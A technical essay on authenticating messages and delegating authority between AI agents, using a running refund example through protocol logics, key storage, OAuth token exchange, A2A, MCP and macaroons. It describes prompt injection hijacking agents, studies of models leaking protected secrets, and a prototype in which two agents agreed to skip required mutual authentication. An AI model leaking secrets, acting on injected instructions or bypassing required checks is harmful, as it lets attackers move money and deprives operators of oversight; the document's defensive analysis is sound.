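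Burrows and colleagues leave text that is neither signed nor encrypted out of the idealised protocol because anyone can forge it. Such text can hint at which key to try, for example, but it proves nothing. A line reading "Message from support agent" therefore adds nothing to the derivation unless something else authenticates it. *On Unifying Some Cryptographic Protocol Logics* (Syverson and van Oorschot, 1994) keeps such text in the analysis because leaving it out can sometimes cause problems, but still relies on keys to identify the sender.

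A signature also doesn't show that the signer knew what it was signing. In the X.509 protocol, a sender could encrypt part of a message and then sign all of it. A third party could remove the signature, add its own and pass on the encrypted part without being able to read it. Burrows and colleagues therefore could not derive that the sender believed the encrypted part, and they recommended signing the data before encrypting it. A similar problem arises when an agent's harness signs a message with an attachment the model never opened.

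### Senders that do not believe what they say

The definition of "said" assumes honesty, since a principal that said X must have believed X at the time. Burrows and colleagues state that they deal only with trustworthy parties and do not try to authenticate an untrustworthy one. Their logic does allow for hostile intruders, but only those without the right keys, which excludes a hijacked support agent because it has them.

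Suppose the support agent signs a fresh message saying that Alice approved the refund. The payments agent's harness concludes that the support agent said this and, by nonce verification, that the support agent believes it. These inferences can go wrong in two ways.

In one case, the model obeys a prompt injection, even though the support agent may have a record showing that Alice refused the refund. The message is authentic and fresh, so under the nonce-verification rule the receiver concludes that the support agent believes the message. The rule fails here because the agent does not believe it.

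In the other case, the model mistakes a forged note from Alice for a real one. The support agent then believes, in the logic's sense, that Alice approved, because it acts on that basis, and nonce verification correctly concludes that it holds this belief. The error occurs if the payments agent's harness also treats the support agent as an authority on what Alice approved. The same thing happens if the model misreads a conversation.

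*Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a paper on identity and authorisation in multi-agent systems, is much more pessimistic in its assumptions than Burrows and colleagues. It assumes that an attacker can control everything any agent's model writes, and trusts only the programs that issue and check credentials. Under these assumptions, a receiver can still learn which agent sent a message, but can't infer that the agent believes it.

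Abadi and Tuttle had already removed the honesty assumption, for reasons that had nothing to do with AI. Some legitimate protocols require a party to forward messages it does not believe. Honesty is also hard to define, because the same protocol may be honest in one environment and dishonest in another. They added the term "says", meaning "said recently", and replaced two of the original rules:

- If X is fresh and Q said X, then Q says X.
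- If Q controls X and Q says X, then X is true.

Lines 7 and 8 of the refund derivation now state that Alice says R, and line 9 follows as before. The harness no longer needs to establish what Alice believes, which suits approvals. The change also removes an oddity in line 7, where Alice "believed" a nonce, which is just a random number.

Under the revised jurisdiction rule, however, "controls" is a stronger assumption. A payments agent's programmer who grants the support agent jurisdiction over what Alice approved must now assume that everything the support agent says about her approvals is true, including that nobody has hijacked its model and that the model has not made a mistake. The advantage is that a lying agent can mislead the harness only on matters where somebody has explicitly granted it jurisdiction.

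Abadi and Tuttle also changed the definition of a good key. In the original logic, a key shared by two parties is good if nobody else will ever discover it, except someone they trust. In their version, the key is good if nobody else uses it to encrypt messages, and secrecy is only one way to ensure this. By the same reasoning, a signing key can become useless without leaking. For example, if a signing service kept the support agent's key secret but signed anything that any program on the machine submitted, a signature would no longer show that the message came from the support agent.

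Their logic has a mark for forwarded text, so that an agent can pass on a message without counting as its author. An agent that puts the mark on something it never received does count as the author. This rule assigns responsibility correctly, but it doesn't help the payments agent detect the lie, because the payments agent cannot see what the support agent received.

Syverson and van Oorschot later combined BAN logic with three of its successors, including Abadi and Tuttle's. They kept "says" and the version of jurisdiction that does not depend on the sender's beliefs. They also added a direct rule for signatures. If K is Q's public key for checking signatures and anyone receives X signed with the matching private key, then Q said X.

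### Speaking for someone else

BAN logic deals with a message from one principal to another, but requests often pass through several principals, as when a person logs in to a workstation and runs a program that asks a server on another machine for a file. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) and *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993) present a theory for such cases. Their theory leaves out freshness, which a system has to check separately, and describes in more detail than BAN logic who speaks through whom.

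The theory starts from the observation that a person cannot make a statement to a computer directly. Only a channel can, such as a wire, a connection to another program or a cryptographic key. When a signature checks out against the public key K, the receiver knows that "K says s", where s is the signed statement. Everything else follows from assumptions about how principals relate to each other:

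- *A speaks for B*, written A ⇒ B: if A says something, we may conclude that B says it too. If Alice's key speaks for Alice, then whatever the key signs, Alice says.
- *A quoting B*, written A|B: A|B says s if A says that B says s. Lampson and colleagues note that B may never have said it, since A "could be mistaken or lying".
- *A controls s*: if A says s, then s is true. For a request, this means that the receiver should grant it.

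A principal can appoint another to speak for it. If Alice says that a new key speaks for her, a receiver may accept the new key as hers. Lampson and colleagues make this a general rule, called handoff, but acknowledge in a footnote that it is too powerful. When the principal is a group, each member speaks for it, so the rule would let any member add new members. If the payments agent accepts refunds from a group of approvers that includes an AI agent, someone who hijacked that agent could add their own key to the group. Abadi and colleagues leave the general rule out of their calculus for this reason.

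Quoting exactly describes names that appear inside a message. If a triage agent includes the line "Message from support agent" in its own signed message, the receiver should record this as the triage agent quoting the support agent. Quoting also has legitimate uses. For example, a harness that runs several subagents can send all their messages over one channel and label each with the subagent's name. Lampson and colleagues point out that these labelled subchannels are no more trustworthy than the main channel. If the harness mislabels a message, a receiver cannot tell.

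### The harness says that the model says that Alice approved

The support agent consists of a harness H and a model M. The model writes that Alice approved the refund, and a program in the harness signs this with a key K. Let r be the request to pay $120 on order 81. The payments agent's harness then knows only that "K says M says Alice says r". To get from there to r, it has to remove one speaker at a time, and each step needs a separate assumption:

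| Assumption | What the payments agent's harness may conclude |
|---|---|
| K speaks for H | H says M says Alice says r |
| H quoting M speaks for M | M says Alice says r |
| M quoting Alice speaks for Alice | Alice says r |
| Alice controls r | r |

A certificate from the company directory can support the assumption about the key, and company policy settles whether Alice controls r.

Assuming that H quoting M speaks for M means trusting the harness to report the model's output accurately. Its accuracy depends on the harness's code and the security of its machine. Lampson and colleagues address the same question for a computer that reports which program it is running. The computer can calculate a digest of the program and check it against a signed list of approved software, but the receiver still has to trust the computer to report the result accurately. A harness could likewise report the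 digest of its model's weights.

The smart cards in *Authentication and Delegation with Smart-cards*, by Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, are a closer parallel. People cannot calculate signatures in their heads, so each user carries a card that signs for them. Anyone relying on the card's signature must trust the card to report what its user believes. The certification authority grants this trust explicitly by stating that the card controls every statement of the form "the user believes X". One design uses a simpler card that signs anything the workstation gives it. Receivers accept that card's signature only together with a certificate from a separate trusted machine, which has checked that the workstation is suitable for that user.

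The assumption that M quoting Alice speaks for Alice is the weakest one. It lets the payments agent treat Alice as having said anything the model reports she said, so anyone who can inject a prompt into the support agent can speak as Alice. Checking the model's digest doesn't prevent this. Lampson and colleagues can treat a digest as evidence of how an ordinary program behaves because they use "program" to mean something that obeys a specification. They suggest, for example, issuing certificates that a program with a given digest contains no virus. But a prompt injection arrives in the input and leaves the weights unchanged, so a model with the correct digest may still write whatever an attacker requests by email.

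One response is to limit the assumption. Howell and Kotz, in *An Access-Control Calculus for Spanning Administrative Domains*, extended the theory so that one principal can speak for another on only some matters. The payments agent might accept the model's reports about Alice only for refunds under $20. This limits the loss on each refund, but an attacker could request many, so the harness would also need to limit the total.

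A better solution is to have the support agent forward Alice's own signed approval. The payments agent's harness then knows that Alice's key says r. If it also knows that the key speaks for Alice and that Alice controls r, it can conclude r. The proof doesn't depend on the support agent's key, harness or model. Lampson and colleagues note that a receiver can likewise fetch a signed message from untrusted storage and still be confident of who signed it. The support agent could delay a refund by losing the approval or refusing to forward it, but it can't forge an approval. The approval has to carry a signature, not a message authentication code that the support agent could have computed itself.

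The harness still has to check that the approval is fresh, because the support agent could forward the same one twice. Lampson and colleagues handle time informally by giving each premise an expiry time, and a conclusion expires as soon as any premise behind it does. If Alice's approval is valid for an hour and her key's certificate is valid for a day, the harness may rely on the two together for at most an hour.

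Sometimes Alice has not approved this particular refund but has authorised the support agent to decide on refunds. Abadi and colleagues' calculus distinguishes "B for A", where A has delegated authority to B, from B merely quoting A. In one of their cases, B signs a request and adds A's name without any certificate from A. The receiver can derive that B says that A makes the request, but has no evidence that A delegated anything to B. With a certificate signed by A, the receiver can derive that B is acting for A.

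In the refund example, a delegation certificate proves that Alice gave the support agent authority, but not that she has heard of order 81. If the support agent acts under the delegation, its message should request the refund in its own name, on Alice's behalf. If it reports her approval, it should attach the approval. A payments agent that accepts a delegation certificate as proof of a reported approval would record a decision that Alice never made. An attacker who hijacks the support agent can also use the delegated authority, within any limits Alice set.

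The payments agent can also act on the request without removing every speaker. In Lampson and colleagues' system, a server could record a request as coming from a user working through a remote machine, and apply different rules than if the user had made it directly. The payments agent could likewise allow refunds under $20 when "H quoting M quoting Alice" requests them. This carries the same financial risk as trusting the model's reports about Alice for small refunds, but the log shows that the approval was only a report.

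### Putting the rules into practice

Ordinary programs can run these checks. Deciding whether a request satisfies a list of rules takes exponential time in the general case, so Abadi and colleagues restricted the rules to a simpler format that mostly requires a program to compare lists of names. Their prototype was fast enough to suggest that the method was practical. *Authentication in the Taos Operating System* (Wobber, Abadi and colleagues, 1994) describes an operating system with the checks built in. One of its components managed credentials and checked them by the formal rules of such a logic, and the system was efficient enough to support a substantial number of users.

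*AuthorityLens* (2026) builds on Lampson and colleagues' account of authority to describe what each participant in an AI agent system may do, such as make a payment directly. A participant may be a person or a language model, as long as the system can attribute each participant's contributions individually. If one harness signs for several models with the same key, attribution depends on the labels that the harness adds before signing.

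## If the model cannot hold the key, what should?

A signature identifies an agent only if nobody else can use the agent's signing key. Giving the key to the model that writes the agent's messages, and having it sign and check messages itself, would be simplest but has three problems. Attackers can get a model to reveal text in its context, all copies of a model share any secrets in its weights, and models make mistakes in long calculations. Newer models leak less and calculate better, but their copies still share any secrets in the weights.

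### Secrets in the context

A key in the context is ordinary text, and only the model's training stops it from repeating the key to someone who asks. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) tested 363 models available through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. Each model was given a random 16-character code and told never to reveal it. An AI agent steered by a researcher then tried to extract the code through ordinary user messages. It succeeded with 296 models, failed with 50, and could not test the other 17.

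Many of the strongest models were among the 50. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 revealed the code, while Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and every OpenAI model from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.1 kept it. Progress was uneven, since the original GPT-5 kept the code but the later GPT-5.4 revealed it. Serpa and colleagues warn that the models that kept the code may still reveal it under untested attacks. They counted only exact copies of the code, so they would have missed partial or disguised leaks.

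A model can leak a secret without writing it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) told eight commercial models to protect a number, and the models refused all 160 direct requests for it. When asked for harmless things, such as lists of numbers of the same length, the models tended to avoid the protected number. This distorted their answers enough for a decoder trained on each model's outputs to infer the number. With Claude Opus 4.6, the decoder recovered every two-digit number and 82% of four-digit numbers. Stronger secrecy instructions made the number easier to recover from this model. Two of the eight models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, leaked nothing measurable about numbers of four or more digits.

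A typical 256-bit signing key is about 77 digits long, and this method was unreliable even with eight. The best decoder got 41% of the digits right, compared with 10% for guessing. A prompt injection was more effective. Fairoze and colleagues used one to make a personal assistant encode a nine-digit US Social Security number in a harmless-looking feature of its replies. With Opus 4.6, they recovered the whole number in 52 of 70 trials. An attacker might be able to extract a longer key piece by piece in the same way, although they did not test this.

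### Secrets in the weights

A developer could instead train the key into the model's weights, which would keep it out of the context but give every conversation with the model access to it. If the support agent and the payments agent run on the same model, either could sign as the other, and a stranger with an account at the same provider could sign as either. A valid signature would therefore show which model wrote a message but not which agent.

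Two running copies of a model differ only in their contexts, so a secret that belongs to one agent has to be in its context unless the operator trains a separate copy for each agent. Training could put each agent's key in its weights, but the operator would have to retrain a copy whenever someone stole its key. Attackers can also try to extract secrets from weights. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) studies models trained to keep secrets, and one of its attacks fills the prompt with examples of an assistant giving its secrets away.

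### Long calculations

Signing a message requires exact arithmetic on very long numbers, and a single wrong digit makes the signature invalid. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that, without written reasoning, most models solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications but even frontier models cannot solve five-digit ones. Models do much better when they can write out their working. *LLM Mental Math* (2025) is an informal test of multiplication with numbers of up to nine digits. No model solved the hardest problem in May 2025, but by June 2026 GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right.

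A real signature takes far more work. With a 2,048-bit RSA key, the numbers have 617 digits, and the textbook method of signing takes about 3,000 multiplications, each followed by finding a remainder. Checking a signature is easier because it usually means raising a number to the power of 65,537, which takes only 17 multiplications. Signing and checking also both require hashing the message.

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, tested whether a model could manage the hashing. They divided the calculation of MD5, an old hash function, into 196 steps. At each step, the model, gpt-oss-120b, had to call the right tool and carry four numbers forward, while ordinary code did the arithmetic. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the chance of completing all 196 is 14%. On one provider's servers, 21 of 105 logged runs produced the correct digest, 13 produced a wrong one,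 and 71 produced none, though some of those were aborted development runs.

Pai and Xian also replaced the arithmetic code with a second copy of the model, which did each calculation three times and took the majority answer. The two copies could compute a correct hash without an exact calculator. Since gpt-oss-120b is a small model by current standards, larger ones can probably do this more reliably.

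A mistake in signing usually does little harm, because the receiver rejects the message and the sender can try again. Mistakes in checking are more dangerous, since a model can write that a signature is valid without calculating anything, perhaps following an instruction in the message. A model that wrote out its calculation of a signature would also put the private key in the text.

Even a model that could calculate perfectly would have little reason to create or check signatures itself, because a program can do both quickly. *Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) measured about 0.1 milliseconds for a program to create a signature on an ordinary computer, and slightly less to check one.

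### Where to keep the key

The key can be in a tool that the model calls, in the harness, in a separate signing service, or in protected hardware. The choice determines whom a receiver has to trust and what it can conclude from a valid signature.

| Where the key is | What the receiver must trust | What a valid signature proves |
|---|---|---|
| A tool the model calls | The tool and its control over who can call it | Someone with access to the tool asked it to sign this text |
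| The harness | The harness's code and the machine it runs on | The harness sent this text as the agent's message |
| A separate signing service | The service, its operator and its way of identifying callers | The service accepted this text from a caller it identified as the agent |
| Protected hardware that attests its code | The chip's maker, the list of approved programs and the programs themselves | An approved program on a genuine chip signed this text |

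*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) describes a device that stores the key and signs when the agent calls it as a tool. The key never enters a program the agent can reach, so a prompt injection can't make the agent reveal it. But the injection can still make the agent request a signature.

**The harness** can hold the key and sign every outgoing message automatically, so the model can't forget to sign or choose which messages to sign. However, many agents can run commands on the same machine. If those commands run under the same user account as the harness, the model may be able to read the key file into its context.

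**A separate service.** Running the signer under another account or on another machine prevents this. Ghosh's protocol also keeps its signer outside the agent's control. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) applies the idea to agents that reach their model through another company's relay, which could alter the model's tool calls on the way back. A gateway in front of the model signs the parts of each response that the agent will act on, and a small program beside the agent checks them. Only these two programs hold private keys, so the relay can't change a $12 refund to $120 unnoticed.

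The service an agent calls can also hold a key. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), each service signs a receipt for the call. An attacker who has taken over the agent can edit its logs but can't forge a receipt from an honest service. The design assumes that at least one of the services is honest, because if they all colluded with the agent's operator, they could invent a history together.

**Protected hardware.** Some chips can also attest which program is running by signing the program's digest with a key the manufacturer has certified. A receiver compares the digest with its list of approved programs. If the harness runs on such a chip and the signing key is available only to the approved version, the receiver can detect a modified harness, even if the agent's operator modified it. But like any check of a program's digest, attestation can't detect a prompt injection.

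Rajagopalan and Rao use "attestation" to mean a signed statement that an operation has finished. Unlike hardware attestation, which identifies the program, such a statement records what a program reports having done.

### Signing whatever the agent asks

If a customer's email hijacks the support agent, the agent's signing tool will still recognise the agent and sign its false report of Alice's approval like any other message.

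Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it has legitimate authority and an attacker tricks it into using that authority for them. Protecting the key better doesn't help, since the attacker never needs to see it.

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested external checks on a model's actions. The system required a valid message authentication code on incoming content and a token, issued in advance, for deleting data, the dangerous action it tested. With both checks on, no attack caused a deletion in 150 trials for each combination of four models and three attack routes, and between 99.3% and 100% of legitimate actions still worked. But those attackers had no key. When a legitimate program signed text that an attacker had written, the system correctly accepted the code as valid. The tool call then went through if that program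 could also issue tokens or if the token check didn't cover the action.

A signer can therefore be more selective. In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, an operator can commit to a target before the agent starts work, and ordinary code then compares each signing request with that commitment. For example, Alice could commit to a $120 refund on order 81 before the support agent opens any email. Without a commitment, the system leaves the decision to a person. Commitments suit planned work better than customer support, where nobody knows in advance which orders will come up.

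The signer could also look up Alice's approval in the approvals database and refuse to sign if it finds none. A valid signature would then be good evidence that she approved, but that evidence comes from the database, which the payments agent's harness could check directly. If the signer can't check a claim, it should sign only a statement it can support, such as "the support agent's model wrote this text", which is true even if the text itself is false.

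### Who decides to check?

Moving the key and the arithmetic out of the model doesn't help if the model can skip the check. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype that shows what can happen when models run the authentication process.

Each agent had a decentralised identifier, which is a name the agent controls. The name leads to a document that lists the agent's public keys and is stored on a shared ledger that agents in other organisations can read. Agents also carried verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about an agent from another party, such as the program that deployed it. To authenticate, an agent signs a package containing its credentials. The receiver checks the agent's signature on the package and the issuer's signature on each credential, and decides whether to trust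 the issuer.

The private keys were in files that served as digital wallets, and tools did the signing and checking. The models did everything else, using system prompts that described the steps in ordinary language. They decided when to call a tool, passed the credentials along and judged whether authentication was complete. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues chose this arrangement partly because a model can interpret credentials written as free text, and partly so that agents could adapt the procedure to the situation.

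They tested it with versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. In two of the processes, new agents authenticated themselves to an issuing agent in their own organisation and received further credentials. In the third, agents from two organisations authenticated each other. GPT-4.1 almost always completed the third process and one of the other two, but often failed at the remaining one, even though the instructions were largely the same. One cause of this difference was that the programs gave the models access to the tools in different ways.

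Some agents forgot data they had already received, and some waited indefinitely after authentication had succeeded. Models also left out required fields or misspelled attribute names when copying credentials, so the signature checks failed. These errors prevented legitimate agents from working together but didn't let an impostor in.

One error did compromise security. An agent failed to authenticate itself, and the two agents agreed that one-way authentication was enough. The issuing process then went ahead, although the system prompts required both sides to authenticate. The cryptographic tools could not prevent this because their code did not control what happened after a failed or missing check.

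If the harness had run the procedure, the agents could not have made this agreement. A harness can withhold a message from the model until the signature check succeeds, and refuse to issue a credential until both sides have authenticated. Running the procedure in the harness would also have been faster, since looking up keys and running the tools took less than 1% of the total time, and waiting for the models took most of the rest.

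Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues plan to move credential handling into ordinary code. The models would still start conversations, decide which credentials to share and interpret free-text claims. The only security failure occurred with models that are now old, and the researchers caution that their results depend on this implementation. Newer models would probably copy credentials more accurately, but an attacker could still try to persuade them to skip a step.

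### Authenticated Workflows

Rajagopalan and Rao designed a system in which the model doesn't get to decide. Every agent and tool has its own key pair, and ordinary code signs each request. The signature covers the request's arguments, the policy that applies to it and a sequence number that prevents replays. Before a tool runs, a piece of code called a policy enforcement point does three things:

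1. It checks the signature with the sender's registered public key.
2. It checks that nobody has substituted a different policy.
3. It combines all the policies that apply, and rejects the request if it breaks any of them.

Rajagopalan and Rao prove that combining policies can only make them stricter. If the company allows refunds of up to $200 and the support department allows up to $150, the limit is $150, and adding more policies can't raise it. An agent therefore can't gain permissions by passing a request through a chain of other agents. However, a missing policy adds no restrictions. If nobody writes the support department's policy, the limit is $200.

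A companion paper, *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026), adds signed prompts and a tamper-evident history. When an agent turns a user's request into a more specific instruction, the new prompt carries the text and signature of both the previous prompt and the original one. A checker can therefore trace the instruction back to the user's request and confirm that it inherited the restrictions.

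The history is a chain of hashes. After each operation, the system computes

new hash = SHA-256(previous hash, signature on the request, result)

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function. If someone later inserts a line into the history saying that Alice is an administrator, the hashes from that point on no longer match. The checker needs a trustworthy copy of an earlier hash to detect this, because anyone who can rewrite the whole history can also recompute the hashes.

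Some providers already use a narrower form of this protection. *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* explains that they return a model's hidden reasoning to the customer's program in encrypted form. The program sends it back with the next request, and the provider rejects it if anything has changed.

The hash chain protects every entry, including false ones. If the support agent opens an email containing a forged note from Alice, the system adds the email to the chain as a genuine result of the email tool. The model then reads the history as text and may still be misled by a passage that sounds like a trusted speaker.

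### Do the test results support the claims?

Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system blocked every attack in 174 test cases without blocking any legitimate request, and argue that an attacker would have to break the cryptography to defeat it. But the 174 cases are 18 attack variants repeated across different software frameworks and settings. Even if the 18 were a random sample of real attacks, the system could still fail to block up to about 15% of such attacks, at 95% confidence.

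Most of the protection also came from the policies. The variants belong to 11 types of attack, and the paper classifies ten as blocked by policy and one as prevented by the cryptographic design. In its worked example, a poisoned document contains an instruction to read a credentials file. The model's request carries a valid signature, but the enforcement point blocks it because a policy forbids reading files with names like that. An attacker could succeed without breaking any cryptography by finding a harmful request that the policies allow.

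In the companion paper, Rajagopalan and Rao claim their system detects all attacks in six categories, but they leave out the details of the evaluation. One category consists of requests that drift away from what the user wanted. The paper lists the defence against these as cryptographic, but the defence relies partly on an optional language model that scores how far a request has drifted. Signatures can protect the texts the model compares, but they can't ensure that its score is accurate. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that the system doesn't verify intentions, prevent an agent from misusing permissions it legitimately has, or ensure that the policies are right.

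The guarantees also depend on the registry of keys, the policy store and the enforcement code working correctly, and on every request passing through that code. If the payments agent can reach the bank through another program that doesn't check signatures, it can make payments that bypass the enforcement code.

Suppose everything works as designed, but an email hijacks the support agent. The agent requests a $120 refund on order 81, which is below the $150 limit. The signature is valid and the policies allow the refund, so the payment goes through. To prevent this, the payment tool's policy can require a separate signed statement that Alice approved the refund. The design supports this rule, but both users and tools can add such statements, so the policy must also specify whose statement counts. If only the approvals system can issue it, after Alice has logged in and approved the refund,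 the support agent can't supply it by lying. But an attacker can still get the statement through the hijacked agent if one of the agent's own tools can issue it on request.

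## What do signatures and delegation records between agents prove today?

Developers who connect agents mostly use existing protocols instead of designing their own signed messages. Depending on the protocol, the payments agent learns from a successful check who published an agent's description, which program is at the other end of a connection, or only that the caller holds a valid token. None of these protocols identifies the model that wrote a request or checks whether the request is truthful.

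### What each protocol signs

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets agents built by different companies find each other and exchange tasks. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes the agent's name, capabilities and skills and how callers must authenticate, according to AWS's *Secure multi-agent orchestration*. The publisher can sign the card. According to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, the signature identifies the key that made it and where a client can fetch the matching public key.

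To rely on a signature, a client needs to know whose key it is checking, so *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* advises clients to decide which signers they accept. Signing is optional, so an attacker can leave the signature out if the client accepts unsigned cards.

The card's signature doesn't cover the messages that follow. According to *A2A Protocol*, a summary of version 1.0, the receiving server must authenticate every request using the credentials in its HTTP headers, which travel separately from the message. The credentials may be a certificate, an OAuth token or an API key, which is a fixed password for programs. An API key shows only that the caller knows the key.

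OAuth is the standard that lets people connect an application to an account, such as their calendar, without giving it their password. An authorization server asks the person for permission and issues the application an access token. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, uses OAuth when a tool server is on the web. Under MCP's *Authorization* (2026), this protection is optional, and tool servers that communicate directly with the agent on the same machine get their credentials in other ways.

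An MCP token is a *bearer token*, which works for anyone who has it, and the client doesn't sign its requests. But a server must reject tokens that the authorization server issued for a different server. If the support agent sends a token to a weather tool, the tool can't reuse it at the payments agent.

Mutual TLS authenticates the connection. Both sides present certificates and sign part of the opening exchange with their private keys, whereas on an ordinary secure website only the server proves its identity. Companies often put a workload identity in the certificate, using a naming standard called SPIFFE. *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse) Internet Drafts*, from the internet standards body IETF (Internet Engineering Task Force), define a workload as software running for a specific purpose, possibly as several instances. Ten copies of the support agent can therefore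 share one name.

HTTP Message Signatures, another IETF standard (RFC 9421), let a sender sign an individual request. The sender chooses which parts to cover, such as the address, some of the headers and a digest of the content, and can add a timestamp and a nonce. Unlike TLS, the signature still protects those parts while the request is in a relay or a queue. But if the signature doesn't cover the digest, a relay can change an amount in the content from $12 to $120 and the signature will still be valid. The receiver therefore has to require that the signature cover the parts it relies on, and check that the digest matches the content.

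| Mechanism | Which key signs what | What the name identifies |
|---|---|---|
| A2A Agent Card | The publisher's key signs the card | An agent service, as its publisher describes it |
| MCP with OAuth | The authorization server's key usually signs the token | The client software and, often, the person who authorised it |
| Mutual TLS with workload identities | Each side's key signs the opening exchange | A workload, which may have many running copies |
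| HTTP Message Signatures | The sender's key signs chosen parts of one request | Whatever the receiver has on file for the key, such as a company or an agent |

An operator could replace the support agent's model, and all of these checks would still succeed. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents work together without sharing their internal thoughts, plans or tools, and presents this privacy as a feature.

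### A refund through three agents

Suppose Alice asks the support agent to refund $120 on order 81. The support agent passes the request to a billing agent, which asks the payments agent to pay. All the agents use mutual TLS.

The payments agent's harness can verify that the billing agent sent the request and that nobody changed it on that connection. It can't verify that the support agent asked for anything, that the amount was $120 when the request left the support agent, or that Alice was involved. In the speaks-for theory, the harness has only the billing agent quoting the support agent quoting Alice. If the billing agent misread $12 as $120, both connections would still pass every check.

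Signing each new request separately doesn't help, because the payments agent sees only the billing agent's signature. The billing agent could attach the support agent's original signed request, which would prove what the support agent asked for but not that Alice wanted it.

MCP forbids agents from passing on Alice's token, because if servers accepted tokens meant for other servers, any server that received her token could use it elsewhere. The billing agent instead needs a new token that the payments agent will accept and that still shows whose authority it is using.

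### How a delegation chain travels

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a way to get one. This standard, also known as RFC 8693, lets an authorization server exchange one token for another. For the refund, the exchange could work like this:

1. Alice authorises the support agent. The authorization server issues a token for use at the billing agent, with Alice as the *subject* and the support agent as the *actor*.
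2. The support agent sends its request and the token to the billing agent.
3. The billing agent sends that token to the authorization server, together with a token that identifies the billing agent, and asks for one to use at the payments agent.
4. The server checks both tokens and its own policy, then issues the new token.
5. The payments agent's harness checks the server's signature, the intended recipient, the expiry time and the permissions.

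Without its expiry time and signature, the new token might look like this:

```json
{
  "sub": "alice",
  "aud": "payments-agent",
  "scope": "refunds",
  "act": {
    "sub": "billing-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
  }
}
```

The payments agent can now verify that, according to the authorization server, the billing agent is acting for Alice and received the task through the support agent, so it doesn't have to rely on the billing agent's own claim. But only the server signed the token, so the payments agent has to trust the server's account of the earlier steps.

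It also can't use the whole chain to decide whether to pay. Jones and colleagues require receivers to consider only the current actor and the token's main contents, and to treat earlier actors as informational only. If the company wants to block refunds that passed through a particular agent, the authorization server has to refuse the exchange. A token can help by listing who may act for its subject.

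The example token covers refunds in general and doesn't specify order 81 or $120, so it shows a general delegation, not Alice's approval of this refund. NIST's *Back to the Future* describes two extensions that could partly address this. Rich Authorization Requests allow more detailed permissions, such as one refund of $120 on order 81, and Transaction Tokens would carry details of the authorization through a chain of calls. These details are good evidence of Alice's decision only if the authorization server showed them to her. If the support agent filled them in under a general permission, they are only the support agent's claim.

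If Alice changes her mind, cancelling her first token doesn't automatically cancel the one the billing agent has obtained, because the exchange doesn't link the two. Short expiry times limit the damage, and a token in one of the standard's examples lasts only a minute. The server should also require the billing agent to authenticate, because otherwise anyone who steals a token can exchange it for others.

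Systems don't yet record the delegation chain in the same way, so two companies may attach different meanings to the same fields. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common format with separate fields for the registered application, the person who gave the authority and the agent using it.

### When the agent logs in as Alice

Many agents use a person's password or API key instead of signatures and delegation records. The payments agent then receives what looks like a request from Alice, whether she clicked a button herself or a hijacked agent sent it. Its logs record Alice as the sender in both cases, so an investigator can't use them to tell which happened.

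In a related arrangement, which Jones and colleagues call *impersonation*, the authorization server gives the agent a token that names only Alice, and receivers treat the agent as if it were her. The server can still limit the token's permissions and lifetime, and it may keep a record of issuing the token to the agent. If Alice instead gives the agent her password, it can do whatever she can, perhaps without anyone else knowing that it exists.

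NIST observes that sharing credentials with agents has become common and recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. Running an agent under someone's user account on their own computer also makes it hard to tell the agent's actions from the person's. Companies can set rules for their own agents, but a shop has little control over its customers' agents and may not be able to tell an agent from a person.

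### Permissions that can only shrink

Token exchange names the participants, but the payments agent can't use it to verify that authority narrowed along the way. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a draft standard, argues that each step should only be able to narrow authority. With ordinary bearer tokens, often only the issuer's policy enforces this limit, and a receiver can't check it from the token.

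Macaroons, which Google researchers introduced in 2014, build the restriction into the token. Suppose the payments agent's harness has a secret key K and gives the support agent a token for refunds of up to $200. It computes a message authentication code over that permission, using a standard function called HMAC. Anyone who later holds the token can add a restriction by using the current code as the key for the next one:

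- s₀ = HMAC(K, "refunds up to $200")
- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "order 81 only")
- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "no more than $120")

The support agent adds the order number and passes on s₁ without s₀. The billing agent adds the lower amount and sends s₂ to the payments agent, along with the text of all three lines. The payments agent's harness recomputes the chain from K, compares the result with s₂ and enforces every restriction. The billing agent can't remove "order 81 only", because it would need s₀, which it can't compute from s₁.

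Only someone who knows K can check a macaroon, and that person can also create new ones. A newer design called Biscuit uses digital signatures instead. The issuer signs the first permission and a new public key, and gives the holder the matching private key. The holder uses that key to sign a further restriction and another new public key, and so on. Anyone can check the whole chain with the issuer's public key, but can't use that key to issue tokens.

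These designs limit what a hijacked agent can do, and agents don't have to ask the authorization server for a new token at every step. But a basic macaroon doesn't show who added each restriction or who has held the token, and neither do the temporary keys in a basic Biscuit. The payments agent could combine one of these tokens with mutual TLS to learn which agent presented it. That still wouldn't show that Alice approved the refund, and a hijacked billing agent could use the token to get $120 paid on order 81 without her approval. A hijacked support agent is more dangerous because it has the original token, which covers any order up to $200.

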